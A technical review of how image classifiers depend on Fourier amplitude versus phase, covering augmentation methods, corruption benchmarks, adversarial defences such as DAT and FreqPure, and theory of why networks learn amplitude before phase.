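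The network trains on the wave pictures alongside ordinary ones, and the loss is averaged over the two groups. Each group has its own batch normalisation, the step that rescales signals inside the network by their running mean and variance. Most of the gain on ImageNet-C depended on this separation. A ResNet-18's mean corruption error was 84.7 with standard training, 84.4 when the wave pictures went through the ordinary layers, and 81.0 with separate normalisation. On CIFAR-10-C, the waves raised accuracy from 73.7% to 83.3% without separate normalisation and to 88.2% with it.

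With a ResNet-50, the error on ImageNet-C was 68.0 for AFA, 72.7 for APR-SP and 66.7 for the two together. Vaish and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for a scene's 3D geometry. There, AFA lowered the error from 76.1 with standard training to 69.8, but APR-SP raised it to 78.4. Training on swapped images can therefore leave a network less robust than standard training does when it is tested on a different set of corruptions.

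APR-SP's score differs so much between these papers that it weakens all the comparisons. The next table gives the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

| Source | Standard training | APR-SP | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80.6 | 65.0 | |
| Yucel and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | 80.6 | 67.4 | 65.8 |
| Vaish and colleagues | 76.7 | 72.7 | 68.0 |

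None of the new methods in the table beats the score that Chen and colleagues first published for APR-SP. Yucel and colleagues and Lee and colleagues say they tested published networks where these were available. Both papers report a 1.6-point advantage over APR-SP, but in each case this is smaller than the gap between the paper's APR-SP score and the original one. In Vaish and colleagues' comparison, APR-SP also had a clean accuracy of only 71.9%, against 75.6% in the original paper, so their version was probably not trained as well.

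### Mixing the amplitudes a network is sensitive to

For new domains, the methods of 2025 return to mixing amplitudes and keeping phases, as Xu and colleagues had done. Frequency-Pixel Connect, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2025, combines labelled pictures with unlabelled ones from the target domain, as Fourier Domain Adaptation does. After mixing amplitudes within a random square of the spectrum, which gives a picture x_f, it blends pixels in two steps:

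x_p = (1 − λ₁) · x₁ + λ₁ · x₂

x_new = (1 − λ₂) · x_f + λ₂ · x_p

Here x₁ is the labelled picture and x₂ comes from the other domain. The method includes the pixel step because amplitude mixing can blur a picture and leave artefacts. The new picture contains the unaltered x₁ with weight λ₂(1 − λ₁), which restores sharp detail, and a faint copy of x₂ with weight λ₁λ₂.

The method beat the best general-purpose alternative in all four tests, by 3.0 points on animals photographed by camera traps in new places (iWildCam), 4.9 on tumour tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17), 6.4 on bird calls recorded with different microphones (BirdCalls) and 9.1 on galaxies imaged with two telescopes (Galaxy10). The scores are accuracy for tumours and galaxies, and F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for animals and birds.

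The successor, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, replaces the random mixing ratio with one that depends on the network. For a picture with label y, it computes how strongly the loss responds to each amplitude:

G(u, v) = |∂ loss(f(x₁), y) / ∂A₁(u, v)|

It rescales G to zero mean and unit variance, then passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and limits the range. The result, D(u, v), takes the place of λ in Xu and colleagues' mixing formula, so each frequency has its own ratio. Where the loss is most sensitive to an amplitude, more of it comes from the target domain. D-GAP then recombines these amplitudes with the phases of x₁ and applies the same two pixel steps. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the phase, which would turn every picture upside down and left to right; presumably this is a misprint.)

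The table shows scores on new domains with parts of the method removed or replaced.

| Training | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls | Galaxy10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of mixing | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| Amplitude mixing only | 35.6 | 95.7 | 37.6 | 77.9 |
| Fixed low-frequency mask in place of gradients | 36.0 | 96.1 | 38.4 | 80.5 |
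| Full D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 | 83.4 |

Amplitude mixing alone provides most of the gain on every dataset, including 23.6 of the 29.1 points gained on Galaxy10. Mixing pixels alone did far worse, so these results support the spectral step much better than the corruption experiments do. The gradients contribute less, since a fixed mask that mixes only low frequencies came within a point of the full method on iWildCam and Camelyon17, and within three points on the other two datasets.

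G measures a network's sensitivity to an amplitude, which may be high because the amplitude identifies the object rather than the domain. Wang and colleagues address this by comparing the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive in different pictures. These frequencies overlapped more between pictures from the same domain but different categories than between pictures from the same category but different domains, though only by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Computing the gradients also slows training, to 90 milliseconds per step compared with 24 for ordinary training and 63 for the method of Xu and colleagues.

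### Where amplitude carries the label

On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, amplitude mixing raised accuracy from 91.4% to 95.7% at new hospitals, and from 92.3% to 98.3% on data from the training domains. If amplitude carried the label, mixing it should have lowered accuracy, and medical images are an obvious place to look for such a drop. *FIESTA* (2024), a paper on outlining structures in medical scans, notes that texture and contrast help to tell tissue types apart, and changing the amplitude alters both.

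Differences in staining between hospitals probably explain much of this. Amplitude mixing varies the overall colour, which is a poor guide to whether tissue is cancerous. The sigmoid also never reaches 1, so some of each original amplitude remains. The Camelyon17 results therefore show that a network can benefit from partial changes to amplitude, but they don't show what a full swap between healthy and cancerous tissue would do.

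Experiments on ordinary pictures suggest that the amount of change in amplitude matters. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of altering amplitude, including mixing, adding random noise and removing it, and found that mixing gave the best average results. Moderate noise (0.5 to 0.7 on their scale) also worked fairly well, but performance fell at 0.9. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues compared mixing artificially generated amplitudes into the originals with replacing the originals entirely. Over seven runs, full replacement gave lower accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. They concluded that the network still needs some of the original amplitude. But a picture with amplitudes from another source also looks less natural, so the lower accuracy could come from that mismatch as well as from missing information about the label.

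Satellite pictures of fields and housing estates contain many repeating patterns, so amplitude should be especially useful for recognising them. *PhaseCLIP* (Catal, Gumus and Ünlü, 2026) gives amplitude and phase as extra inputs to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. It inserts small trainable modules into CLIP's image encoder and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. Some modules apply a Fourier transform to 16 by 16 pixel patches, and others apply one to the grid of signals inside the first six layers. A third set strengthens or weakens signals in the last six layers without using a Fourier transform. Training uses 1 to 32 labelled pictures per category.

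On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use categories, the version that uses only amplitude averaged 86.8% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the best method without frequency modules. Amplitude appears to help here, although the modules that don't use the spectrum may have contributed to the lead. The effect of phase is harder to establish. The table gives mean accuracy over five satellite datasets.

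| What the modules read | Passes through the training pictures | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude only | 100 | 82.4% |
| Amplitude and phase in parallel | 100 | 82.9% |
| Amplitude first, then phase | 200 | 84.2% |
| Phase first, then amplitude (PhaseCLIP) | 200 | 84.3% |

Catal and colleagues attribute PhaseCLIP's 1.9-point gain over the amplitude-only version to phase. But PhaseCLIP was trained for twice as long, and they report no amplitude-only run of the same length. The modules in the final PhaseCLIP use only amplitude and those in the reverse version use only phase, yet the two versions, which both had the longer training, perform practically the same.

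PhaseCLIP's gains also shrink with more training pictures, which one would expect if the amplitude-only version had trained too little. With one picture per category on EuroSAT, all ten pictures fit into a single batch, so the amplitude-only version made about 100 updates and PhaseCLIP about 200. PhaseCLIP led by 3.8 points in that setting, but by only 0.7 with 32 pictures per category. The parallel version is the fairest test of phase because it trained for 100 passes, like the amplitude-only version. It gained half a point, with 55% more trainable parameters.

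The modules may also make poor use of phase. They average raw angles over several waves, so 179° and −179°, which are almost the same angle, average to 0°. A better summary of phase might show a larger benefit.

### Corruption benchmarks in 2026

ImageNet-C is still a standard benchmark, according to *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), but large pretrained models now have far lower error on it than APR and its successors. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for several such models, each left unchanged except for an added linear classifier trained on ImageNet. The seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, which learned from pictures without labels, has a mean corruption error of 19.6. Its predecessor DINOv2 scores 24.1, and two models trained on pictures with text, PEcore and SigLIP 2, score 22.7 and 30.0. The best result in Yucel and colleagues' comparison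 was 56.1, from a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment, AugMix and HybridAugment++ together.

These models differ from a ResNet-50 in size, design, training data and image resolution, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The gap does show that a network can become far more robust to ImageNet-C without a training method built around phase.

Small models still do poorly on other corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers with a technique that speeds them up by reducing the number of image patches they process. At the highest severity, they classified 47% to 51% of pictures correctly on ImageNet-C-bar and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC. With bit errors in the image data, accuracy was 16% to 17%.

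*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models, which combine vision and language, under ten corruptions. The design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur, and fine-tuning sometimes weakened a useful preference for shape. The paper also cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

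It is uncertain whether large pretrained models would still gain from amplitude mixing. The augmentations help transformers as well as convolutional networks. HybridAugment++ lowered the ImageNet-C error of Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, from 59.5 to 54.8, though clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. AFA lowered the ImageNet-C error of a compact transformer with convolutional layers from 70.7 to 61.0. Wang and colleagues applied D-GAP to a pretrained ViT-B/16 and a pretrained ConvNeXt-Tiny, where it improved on the best rival by 0.8 to 1.4 points, but they tested it on new domains rather than corruption. All these networks are much smaller than DINOv3 and started from higher error rates, so models of its scale may not gain as much.

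## From 2023: defences against attack that treat amplitude and phase separately

Tan and colleagues split PGD-attacked images into amplitude and phase spectra, and found that the attacked phases harmed ordinary networks more than the attacked amplitudes did. From 2023, several groups built defences that treat the two spectra differently. Some changed adversarial training. Others left the network unchanged and either added a learned pattern to each image or cleaned the image before classifying it.

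An adaptive attack takes the whole defence into account. If the defence alters pictures at test time, for example, the attack can compute gradients through that step. An attack computed on the network alone can fail just because the step changes the picture in a way the attack didn't allow for. Accuracy under a non-adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when the attack is AutoAttack.

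### Changing adversarial training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Phase-aware Adversarial Defense for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that ordinary networks are not robust enough to perturbations of phase. Their defence combines adversarial training on phase perturbations with a processing step that weakens the attack in the amplitude spectrum. They report significant gains against several attacks, including adaptive ones. Unlike APR, which varies the amplitude and keeps the phase, this training disturbs the phase. If it works, it is probably because the network learns to tolerate errors in phase rather than to prefer phase to amplitude.

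Li and colleagues went back to disturbing amplitude. In a first experiment, they mixed the amplitudes of each training picture with those of another picture chosen at random, then ran PGD training. The network became more accurate on attacked pictures and on pictures with only the attacked phase, while its accuracy on attacked amplitudes hardly changed. But a randomly chosen partner can be so different that the mixed picture is hard to recognise, or so similar that the network learns nothing from the change.

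Their full method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), therefore trains a small second network, the generator, to produce the amplitudes. Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator receives random noise and the classifier's output for a picture x, and returns an amplitude spectrum A_G.
2. The program mixes this with the picture's own amplitude, A_mix = λ·A_G + (1 − λ)·A, with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
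3. Combining A_mix with the phase of x gives a recombined picture x̂, which keeps the label of x.
4. A five-step attack perturbs both x and x̂.
5. The classifier changes its weights to lower the loss below, and the generator changes its own to raise it.

loss = ½ · [L(x) + L(x̂)] + ω · D(f(x), f(x̂))

L is a TRADES-type loss. D measures how much the outputs for x and x̂ differ, and ω is its weight. As in AFA, the two kinds of image have separate batch normalisation.

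The generator is used only during training. The trained model is an ordinary network without randomness, so AutoAttack, which has full access to it, is a fair test. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 under attacks limited to 8/255. SCARL is a rival method from 2023, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 categories of 64 by 64 pixel pictures.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
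|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.8% | 47.6% | 57.3% | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 49.4% | 57.9% | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| SCARL | 80.7% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| DAT | 84.2% | 51.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% | 17.5% |

DAT improved both clean and robust accuracy, which is unusual. Its lead over the best competing method on CIFAR-10 was 3.0 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. The smaller lead is probably real, since these are averages over seven runs that varied by about 0.15 points.

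Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version of DAT | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recombined pictures | 52.8% | 49.5% | 24.9% |
| Amplitudes from random pictures, no generator | 55.3% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| Generated amplitudes only, no mixing | 55.6% | 50.1% | 25.4% |
| Shared batch normalisation | 53.1% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
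| Full method | 57.6% | 51.4% | 27.1% |

Mixing in amplitudes from random pictures (second row) is the most direct test of the idea behind APR. Under AutoAttack, it gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, less than the variation between runs, and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100. Most of DAT's improvement came from the generator, which produces amplitudes chosen to raise the loss. Its pictures are harder to classify and more varied, and either property could help without making the network rely more on phase.

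None of these defences' results show that attention to phase, rather than something else, causes the robustness. One could test this by training a second generator that alters phases and keeps amplitudes, matching the two generators for how much they change the pictures, and comparing the resulting networks under AutoAttack. One would also have to count how often each network follows phase or amplitude on swapped images, to check that its reliance had changed. The phase generator might help too, because Tan and colleagues found that training on AP images, which keep the clean amplitude, also worked better than training on ordinary adversarial images.

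Li and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training drives the weights on amplitude features to zero. They treat the network's last layer as taking separate amplitude and phase features as inputs, and assume that the altered training pictures change the amplitude features more than the phase features.

But convolutional networks mix the amplitude and phase spectra, so their features don't separate cleanly into the two. Noise in a feature also normally shrinks its weight without removing it. In a least-squares fit with a single feature of variance v, adding independent noise of variance s² multiplies the weight by v/(v + s²), so noise with the same variance as the feature halves the weight. The weaker conclusion also agrees better with Li and colleagues' view that the network still needs some of the original amplitude.

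### Adding learned prompts

Adversarial training is slow and changes the whole network. Xu, Liu and colleagues instead keep a trained network fixed and add learned patterns, called prompts, to the spectra of each picture it receives. Every category has a phase prompt p and an amplitude prompt a, which change a picture with phase P and amplitude A to

new phase = P + p, new amplitude = A + w·a

where w is a weight shared by all categories. The inverse transform then gives the prompted picture.

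Each prompt starts as the spectrum of a random training picture from its category. Training adjusts the prompts to lower the sum of four losses. The first two penalise wrong answers, one on clean pictures and the other on attacked ones, when each picture carries the prompts of its true category. The third keeps the prompted version of an attacked picture close to the clean original. The fourth uses pictures carrying the prompts of a random wrong category and penalises the network unless the true category still scores higher than the wrong one.

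The last loss is necessary because the true category is unknown at test time. The network first classifies the picture without prompts, the program adds the prompts for the predicted category, and the network classifies the result. If the attack has worked, the first prediction is wrong and the prompts belong to the wrong category. When Xu and colleagues left this loss out, an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell to 10%, the level expected by chance. With all four losses, it was 87.1%.

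Xu and colleagues tested how much each spectrum contributes by giving one kind of prompt a weight of 1 and the other 0.01. On an ordinary network, accuracy under PGD was 34.4% with phase prompts and 5.6% with amplitude prompts. On an adversarially trained network, amplitude prompts did better (50.9% to 47.7%) but lowered clean accuracy from about 84% to 74%. This agrees with the earlier finding that ordinary networks, unlike adversarially trained ones, are more vulnerable to changes in phase.

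In the final method, the program updates w every five passes through the data, multiplying it by the ratio of the accuracy with amplitude prompts alone to the accuracy with phase prompts alone. For ordinary networks, w ended at 0, so that version of the defence changes only phase. For adversarially trained networks, it ended between 0.26 and 0.33.

These weights exaggerate the difference between the spectra because w is multiplied 20 times in a training run of 100 passes. If w starts at 1 and amplitude prompts are always 94% as accurate as phase prompts, w ends at 0.29. If they are always 70% as accurate, it ends below 0.001. A final weight of 0 therefore doesn't mean that amplitude prompts were useless.

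Against an attacker who doesn't know about the prompts, the gains look large. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0% to 37.3%, though its clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.1%. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 rose from 44.9% to 52.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. Prompts trained on one network also worked on others. With prompts from the ResNet-18, an ordinary VGG-19 reached 34.3% under AutoAttack and a Swin Transformer reached 10.1%.

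Two of Xu and colleagues' controls make the result for the adversarially trained network less impressive. A single pair of prompts shared by all categories gave 51.9%, so the patterns specific to each category added only 0.4 points. Gaussian blur without prompts gave 55.5%, but lowered clean accuracy to 78.6%. Since blur changes almost only the amplitudes, an unlearned change to amplitude protected this network better than the learned prompts did. Xu and colleagues used the blur to check that prompts do more than soften edges, and they do seem to, since blur and prompts together gave 57.4%.

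For an attacker who knows the prompts, Xu and colleagues retrained them against an attack computed on prompted pictures.

| Network with prompts | Clean | Adaptive attack, 20 steps | Adaptive attack, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 28.0% | 17.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 84.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

The ordinary network lost another ten points of accuracy when the number of steps doubled, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. The attack's formula also uses the prompts of the true category, while the defence uses those of the predicted one, so an attack that followed the defence's actual procedure might be stronger. The adversarially trained network lost little accuracy, but it had scored 46.8% without prompts when Xu and colleagues split its attacked images into amplitude and phase spectra, so the prompts may add almost nothing. These adaptive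 tests also used simple gradient steps, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

### Why damage grows with frequency

To design defences that clean pictures, researchers need to know which parts of a picture an attack leaves intact. Pei and colleagues found that attacks damage both the amplitude and phase spectra more at higher frequencies.

For phase, we would expect this even from an attack that doesn't target fine detail. The same perturbation shifts the phase of a weak wave more than that of a strong one, and amplitude in photographs falls roughly as 1/f. A small perturbation with equal energy at every frequency therefore shifts phase by an angle roughly proportional to f.

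The same reasoning doesn't predict a steep rise for amplitude. An attack with equal energy at every frequency would change strong and weak amplitudes by similar absolute amounts, though the change would be a larger fraction of the weak ones. If the absolute damage rises steeply, the attack must put more energy into fine waves.

Which frequencies an attack distorts most may depend on the network. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, show perturbations computed for three ImageNet networks. Most of the distortion is at high frequencies for a ResNet-50, but at middle and low frequencies for the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. A defence that relies on the low frequencies of an attacked picture might therefore suit convolutional networks better, and Pei and colleagues tested theirs on convolutional classifiers.

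### Cleaning pictures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. To clean an attacked picture, a program adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining.

The added noise drowns part of the picture as well. Pei and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the resulting phase error, in squared radians, where SNR is the strength of a wave divided by the strength of the noise at the same frequency:

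variance = 1/√(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1

For strong waves this is close to 1/(2·SNR²). A wave five times as strong as the noise typically shifts in phase by about 8°, and one twice as strong by about 23°. The full formula has no finite value when the noise is as strong as the wave, so it can't describe the faintest detail, where the diffusion model must do most of the restoring.

Their method, FreqPure, uses the attacked picture to guide the restoration. At each denoising step it does the following:

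1. Estimate the clean picture from the current noisy one, and split the estimate into amplitude and phase.
2. Replace the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with those of the attacked picture.
3. Keep each low-frequency phase within a fixed distance of the phase in the attacked picture.
4. Leave the higher frequencies to the diffusion model, recombine the spectra and continue to the next step.

Pei and colleagues copy the low-frequency amplitudes from the attacked picture, because attacks barely change them. They only keep each estimated phase within a set distance of the attacked picture's phase, because copying the phases would bring back some of the attack. If that distance were 10° and the attacked picture had a phase of 40°, an estimate of 60° would move to 50°, while an estimate of 45° would stay the same.

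The next table compares FreqPure with adversarial training and an earlier diffusion method on CIFAR-10. All three results use a Wide ResNet of the same size and an attack limit of 8/255. Pei and colleagues tested the cleaning methods on 512 pictures, because attacks through a diffusion model take a long time.

| Defence | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2021) | 88.5% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
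| Earlier diffusion cleaning (2022) | 90.1% | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| FreqPure | 92.2% | 59.4% | 77.4% |

The attacks were adaptive, meaning that they accounted for the cleaning. Because the cleaning is random, each attack step averaged the gradient over 20 runs. Computing exact gradients through a long chain of denoising steps takes a lot of computation, so the attacks used an approximate version of the process. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because it is difficult to compute gradients both accurately and quickly.

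That difficulty shows in the results. AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as PGD, as it was against the adversarially trained network, but against FreqPure it was 18 points weaker, which suggests that it missed perturbations that exist. PGD had 200 steps and AutoAttack 100, which may be part of the reason. A further attack, which replaces the difficult gradient with a cruder approximation, left FreqPure with 89.1% accuracy.

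PGD was the most successful of these attacks, so FreqPure's robust accuracy is at most 59.4%. This is below the adversarially trained network's 63.4%, though FreqPure's clean accuracy is higher. The same holds for a larger Wide ResNet, where FreqPure scored 62.5% under PGD and the best adversarially trained network scored 66.6% under AutoAttack.

Pei and colleagues tested the two spectral steps separately under AutoAttack. With neither step, accuracy was 71.7%. Constraining the phase raised it to 76.2%, and copying the amplitude raised it to 77.4%, the same as using both steps. Adding the phase step to the amplitude step improved only clean accuracy, from 89.1% to 92.2%. Since AutoAttack seems unreliable here, these figures are a poor measure of real robustness, but in this test low-frequency amplitude contributed at least as much as phase.

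### Perturbations of one spectrum

Most attacks change pixels and so disturb amplitude and phase together. Amerehi and Healy tested how well diffusion cleaning removes perturbations to amplitude, phase or pixels alone, and to combinations of these. Their attacks balanced the size of the change against its effect on the classifier, with no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet before and after cleaning.

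| Perturbation | ResNet-50, attacked | ResNet-50, cleaned | ViT-B, attacked | ViT-B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 13.0% | 67.1% | 1.9% | 74.7% |
| Phase | 12.7% | 67.0% | 1.9% | 75.0% |
| Pixels | 1.2% | 64.3% | 0.2% | 74.5% |
| All three | 1.0% | 64.3% | 0.1% | 74.7% |

On the ResNet-50, perturbations of pixels, alone or combined with perturbations of both spectra, were the hardest to remove. They had also done the most damage before cleaning, so they may simply have been stronger. The gap of nearly three points is also not large, given that results for the same perturbation varied by 1.2 to 1.7 points. On ViT-B and Swin-B, the differences after cleaning were too small to rank the perturbations.

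Magnitude and phase perturbations did almost equal harm to each network, and the difference remained small after adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 48.0% under the magnitude attack and 49.6% under the phase attack, compared with 29.5% when the attack changed pixels. An attacker who can change only one spectrum seems to do about as well with either, at least when the attacker can choose the size of the change. The results for split PGD images are consistent with this, because the two parts of those images came from an attack designed to use both at once.

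The scores on cleaned pictures hold only against an attacker who doesn't expect the cleaning, because Amerehi and Healy computed the perturbations on the classifier alone. Cleaning lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures, from 76.7% to 70.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 80.5% to 76.0% for ViT-B.

### Scores on the public leaderboard

The RobustBench leaderboard uses results from AutoAttack and, where available, from adaptive attacks. Its rules, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, exclude defences that involve randomness or run an optimisation loop at test time. The stated reason is that such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. FreqPure uses randomness, so its 77.4% under AutoAttack doesn't count as beating the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 entry, which was at 73.71% in April 2026.

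DAT is the easiest of these defences to compare with that figure. In Li and colleagues' main comparisons, its best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack is 58.1%, from a Wide ResNet trained with two additional techniques against overfitting. That is more than 15 points below the top entry and 0.2 points above the best competing method in the same comparison. Much of the gap to the top entry is probably due to training data and network size. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the ranking, in which the first two entries, scoring 71.07% and 70.69%, are very large networks trained with 50 million extra synthetic images.

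Pei and colleagues report 59.8% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 with FreqPure on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their table scores 39.1%. But that lead was measured using PGD with approximate gradients, and a random defence would not be eligible for the leaderboard on ImageNet either.

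## 2026: why networks learn from amplitude first

Chen and colleagues assumed that ordinary training makes convolutional networks depend more on amplitude than on phase, but did not explain why. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, published in May 2026, Ricci, Merger and Goldt propose that this happens because amplitude is much easier to learn. They tested their networks repeatedly during training, whereas most earlier experiments tested networks after training had finished.

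### Cotton and lace

They trained a small network to output 1 for cotton and −1 for lace, using greyscale patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs of the two materials. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units, each connected to all 256 pixels, so nothing in its design favoured edges.

Throughout training, they tested the network on held-out patches and on altered copies of them. Each copy kept the original patch's amplitudes and label but took its phases from a patch of the other material. A network that used only amplitude would do equally well on both sets, while one that used only phase would classify cotton patches with lace phases as lace.

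At first the network learned almost nothing. When its error began to fall, the error was about the same on intact and swapped patches, so the network was telling the materials apart by amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped patches than on the intact ones, which means it had begun to use phase. The curves are averages over eight random starts.

This test shows that phase came to matter, but not that it came to matter more than amplitude. The score on swapped patches would worsen even if amplitude still decided most answers. If the lace was paler than the cotton and the patches' average brightness had not been removed, part of the early success may also have come from that brightness, which follows the amplitudes in a swap.

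### Pairs of pixels come before larger groups

The explanation relies on the link between amplitude and pairs of pixels. For a single image, the amplitude spectrum is equivalent to the autocorrelation. A similar rule holds for a class of images if it is translation-invariant, which here means that the average product of two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. Patches of cloth come close to this because one piece of the cloth looks much like the next.

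To see why, treat each patch as a row of N pixels with its average removed, and take the coefficients X_k and X_l of two different waves. Shifting every patch by one pixel multiplies the product of X_k and the complex conjugate of X_l by e^(−2πi(k−l)/N). In a translation-invariant class, the shift can't change the average of this product, so the average must be zero. That leaves only the averages of |X_k|², the squared amplitudes. Amplitude therefore fixes every pairwise correlation in the class, and phase can affect only higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels.

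Networks were already known to learn in this order. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) fitted a Gaussian distribution to each CIFAR-10 category and drew artificial pictures from it. These had the right averages and pairwise correlations but no other structure. For about the first 50 training steps, a ResNet-18 trained on the artificial pictures classified real pictures as accurately as one trained on real pictures. With more realistic artificial pictures, from a diffusion model, the match lasted about 2,000 steps.

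The same order appeared in a vision transformer and in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it does not require convolution or random starting weights. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) reports the same order for artificial data with adjustable higher-order statistics.

However, CIFAR-10 photographs are not translation-invariant. The average ship picture probably has water at the bottom, and that average has phases of its own. The first 50 steps therefore show a bias toward simple statistics, which in photographs are not quite the same as amplitude.

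### A signal in one phase

To calculate how much harder phase is to learn, Ricci and colleagues designed an artificial task in which they could control both spectra. The learner has to tell pure noise from noise with one altered phase. They make an example of the altered class as follows:

1. Draw a row of N pixels from a Gaussian distribution with a translation-invariant covariance, and transform it. The phases of such noise are independent and evenly spread around the circle.
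2. Choose one wave, the same for every example, and leave all the amplitudes and the phases of the other waves alone.
3. Replace the phase φ of the chosen wave with φ + ε·sin φ + U, where ε is a fixed strength and U is 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° at random.
4. Give the mirror-image coefficient the opposite phase, and transform back.

The sine term pushes phases on both sides of 180° towards that value, so they cluster there. A cluster around a single angle would give the wave a preferred position, which would break translation invariance and show up in the pairwise correlations. The random quarter turns prevent this by spreading the phases over four clusters. Averages of products of two or three pixels are then exactly the same as for noise, and the first difference appears in products of four.

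The two classes differ only slightly. Let u and v be the cosine and sine patterns of the chosen wave, scaled to length 1, and suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction. If we multiply each example by u, pixel by pixel, and add up the products, the fourth power of the sum averages 3 for pure noise. For the altered class, it averages about 3.38 when ε = 1.2, the value in the paper's simulations. The altered class has the same average for v, and an average of about 2.62 halfway between u and v. The two classes are identical in any direction at right angles to both u and v.

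### Why phase alone takes so many examples

The learner in the theory is a single neuron. Its N weights form a vector w of length 1, and its output is σ(w·x), where x is the example and σ is a smooth function. Online stochastic gradient descent trains the neuron on one new example at a time. After each example, it changes w slightly to lower the loss 1 − y·σ(w·x), where the label y is 1 or −1, and then rescales w to length 1.

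The overlaps α_u = w·u and α_v = w·v measure how far the neuron has found the pattern. With a flat spectrum, the loss averaged over all possible examples is

L(w) = 1 − c₁(α_u⁴ + α_v⁴) + c₂·α_u²·α_v² + higher powers

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The lowest powers of the overlaps have a total degree of 4, and this number is the information exponent. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced it for problems with one hidden direction. They defined it as the degree of the first non-zero term when the average loss is expanded around an overlap of zero.

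The exponent matters because a random w is almost at right angles to any given pattern. Its overlap starts at about 1/√N, and so close to zero a fourth power is nearly flat. The useful part of each step is then tiny compared with the random pull of the individual example. A rough calculation in the appendix by Ricci and colleagues makes the overlap grow as

dα/dt = α⁵/N

where t counts examples. Starting from 1/√N, the overlap needs about N/(4α⁴) = N³/4 examples to become large. If the exponent were 2, the same reasoning would give dα/dt = α/N. The overlap would then grow exponentially and need only about ½·N·log N examples.

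The table shows the rates that Ben Arous and colleagues proved, without constants or extra logarithms.

| Information exponent | Examples needed | For N = 256, the size of a cotton patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 256 |
| 2 | N log N | 1,400 |
| 3 | N² | 66,000 |
| 4 | N³ | 17 million |

Ben Arous and colleagues also showed that for exponents of 2 or more, this initial search uses nearly all the examples. Once the overlap is appreciable, the rest of the learning is quick.

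Ricci and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for their own task. When the spectrum is flat and the steps are suitably small, online gradient descent fails to find the altered wave if it has far fewer than N³ examples, and succeeds if it has far more than N³·log²N. In simulations with N = 100, it failed when the number of examples was proportional to N or N² and succeeded when the number was proportional to N³.

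The theorem covers only one training method, and phase may be easier to learn with others. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) studies a related task with Gaussian inputs and a label that depends on one direction. In that task, smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples required from N^(k−1) to N^(k/2) for exponents k above 2. For an exponent of 4, that is a reduction from N³ to N². *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) proves the same N² for a problem closer to this one, finding a single non-Gaussian direction.

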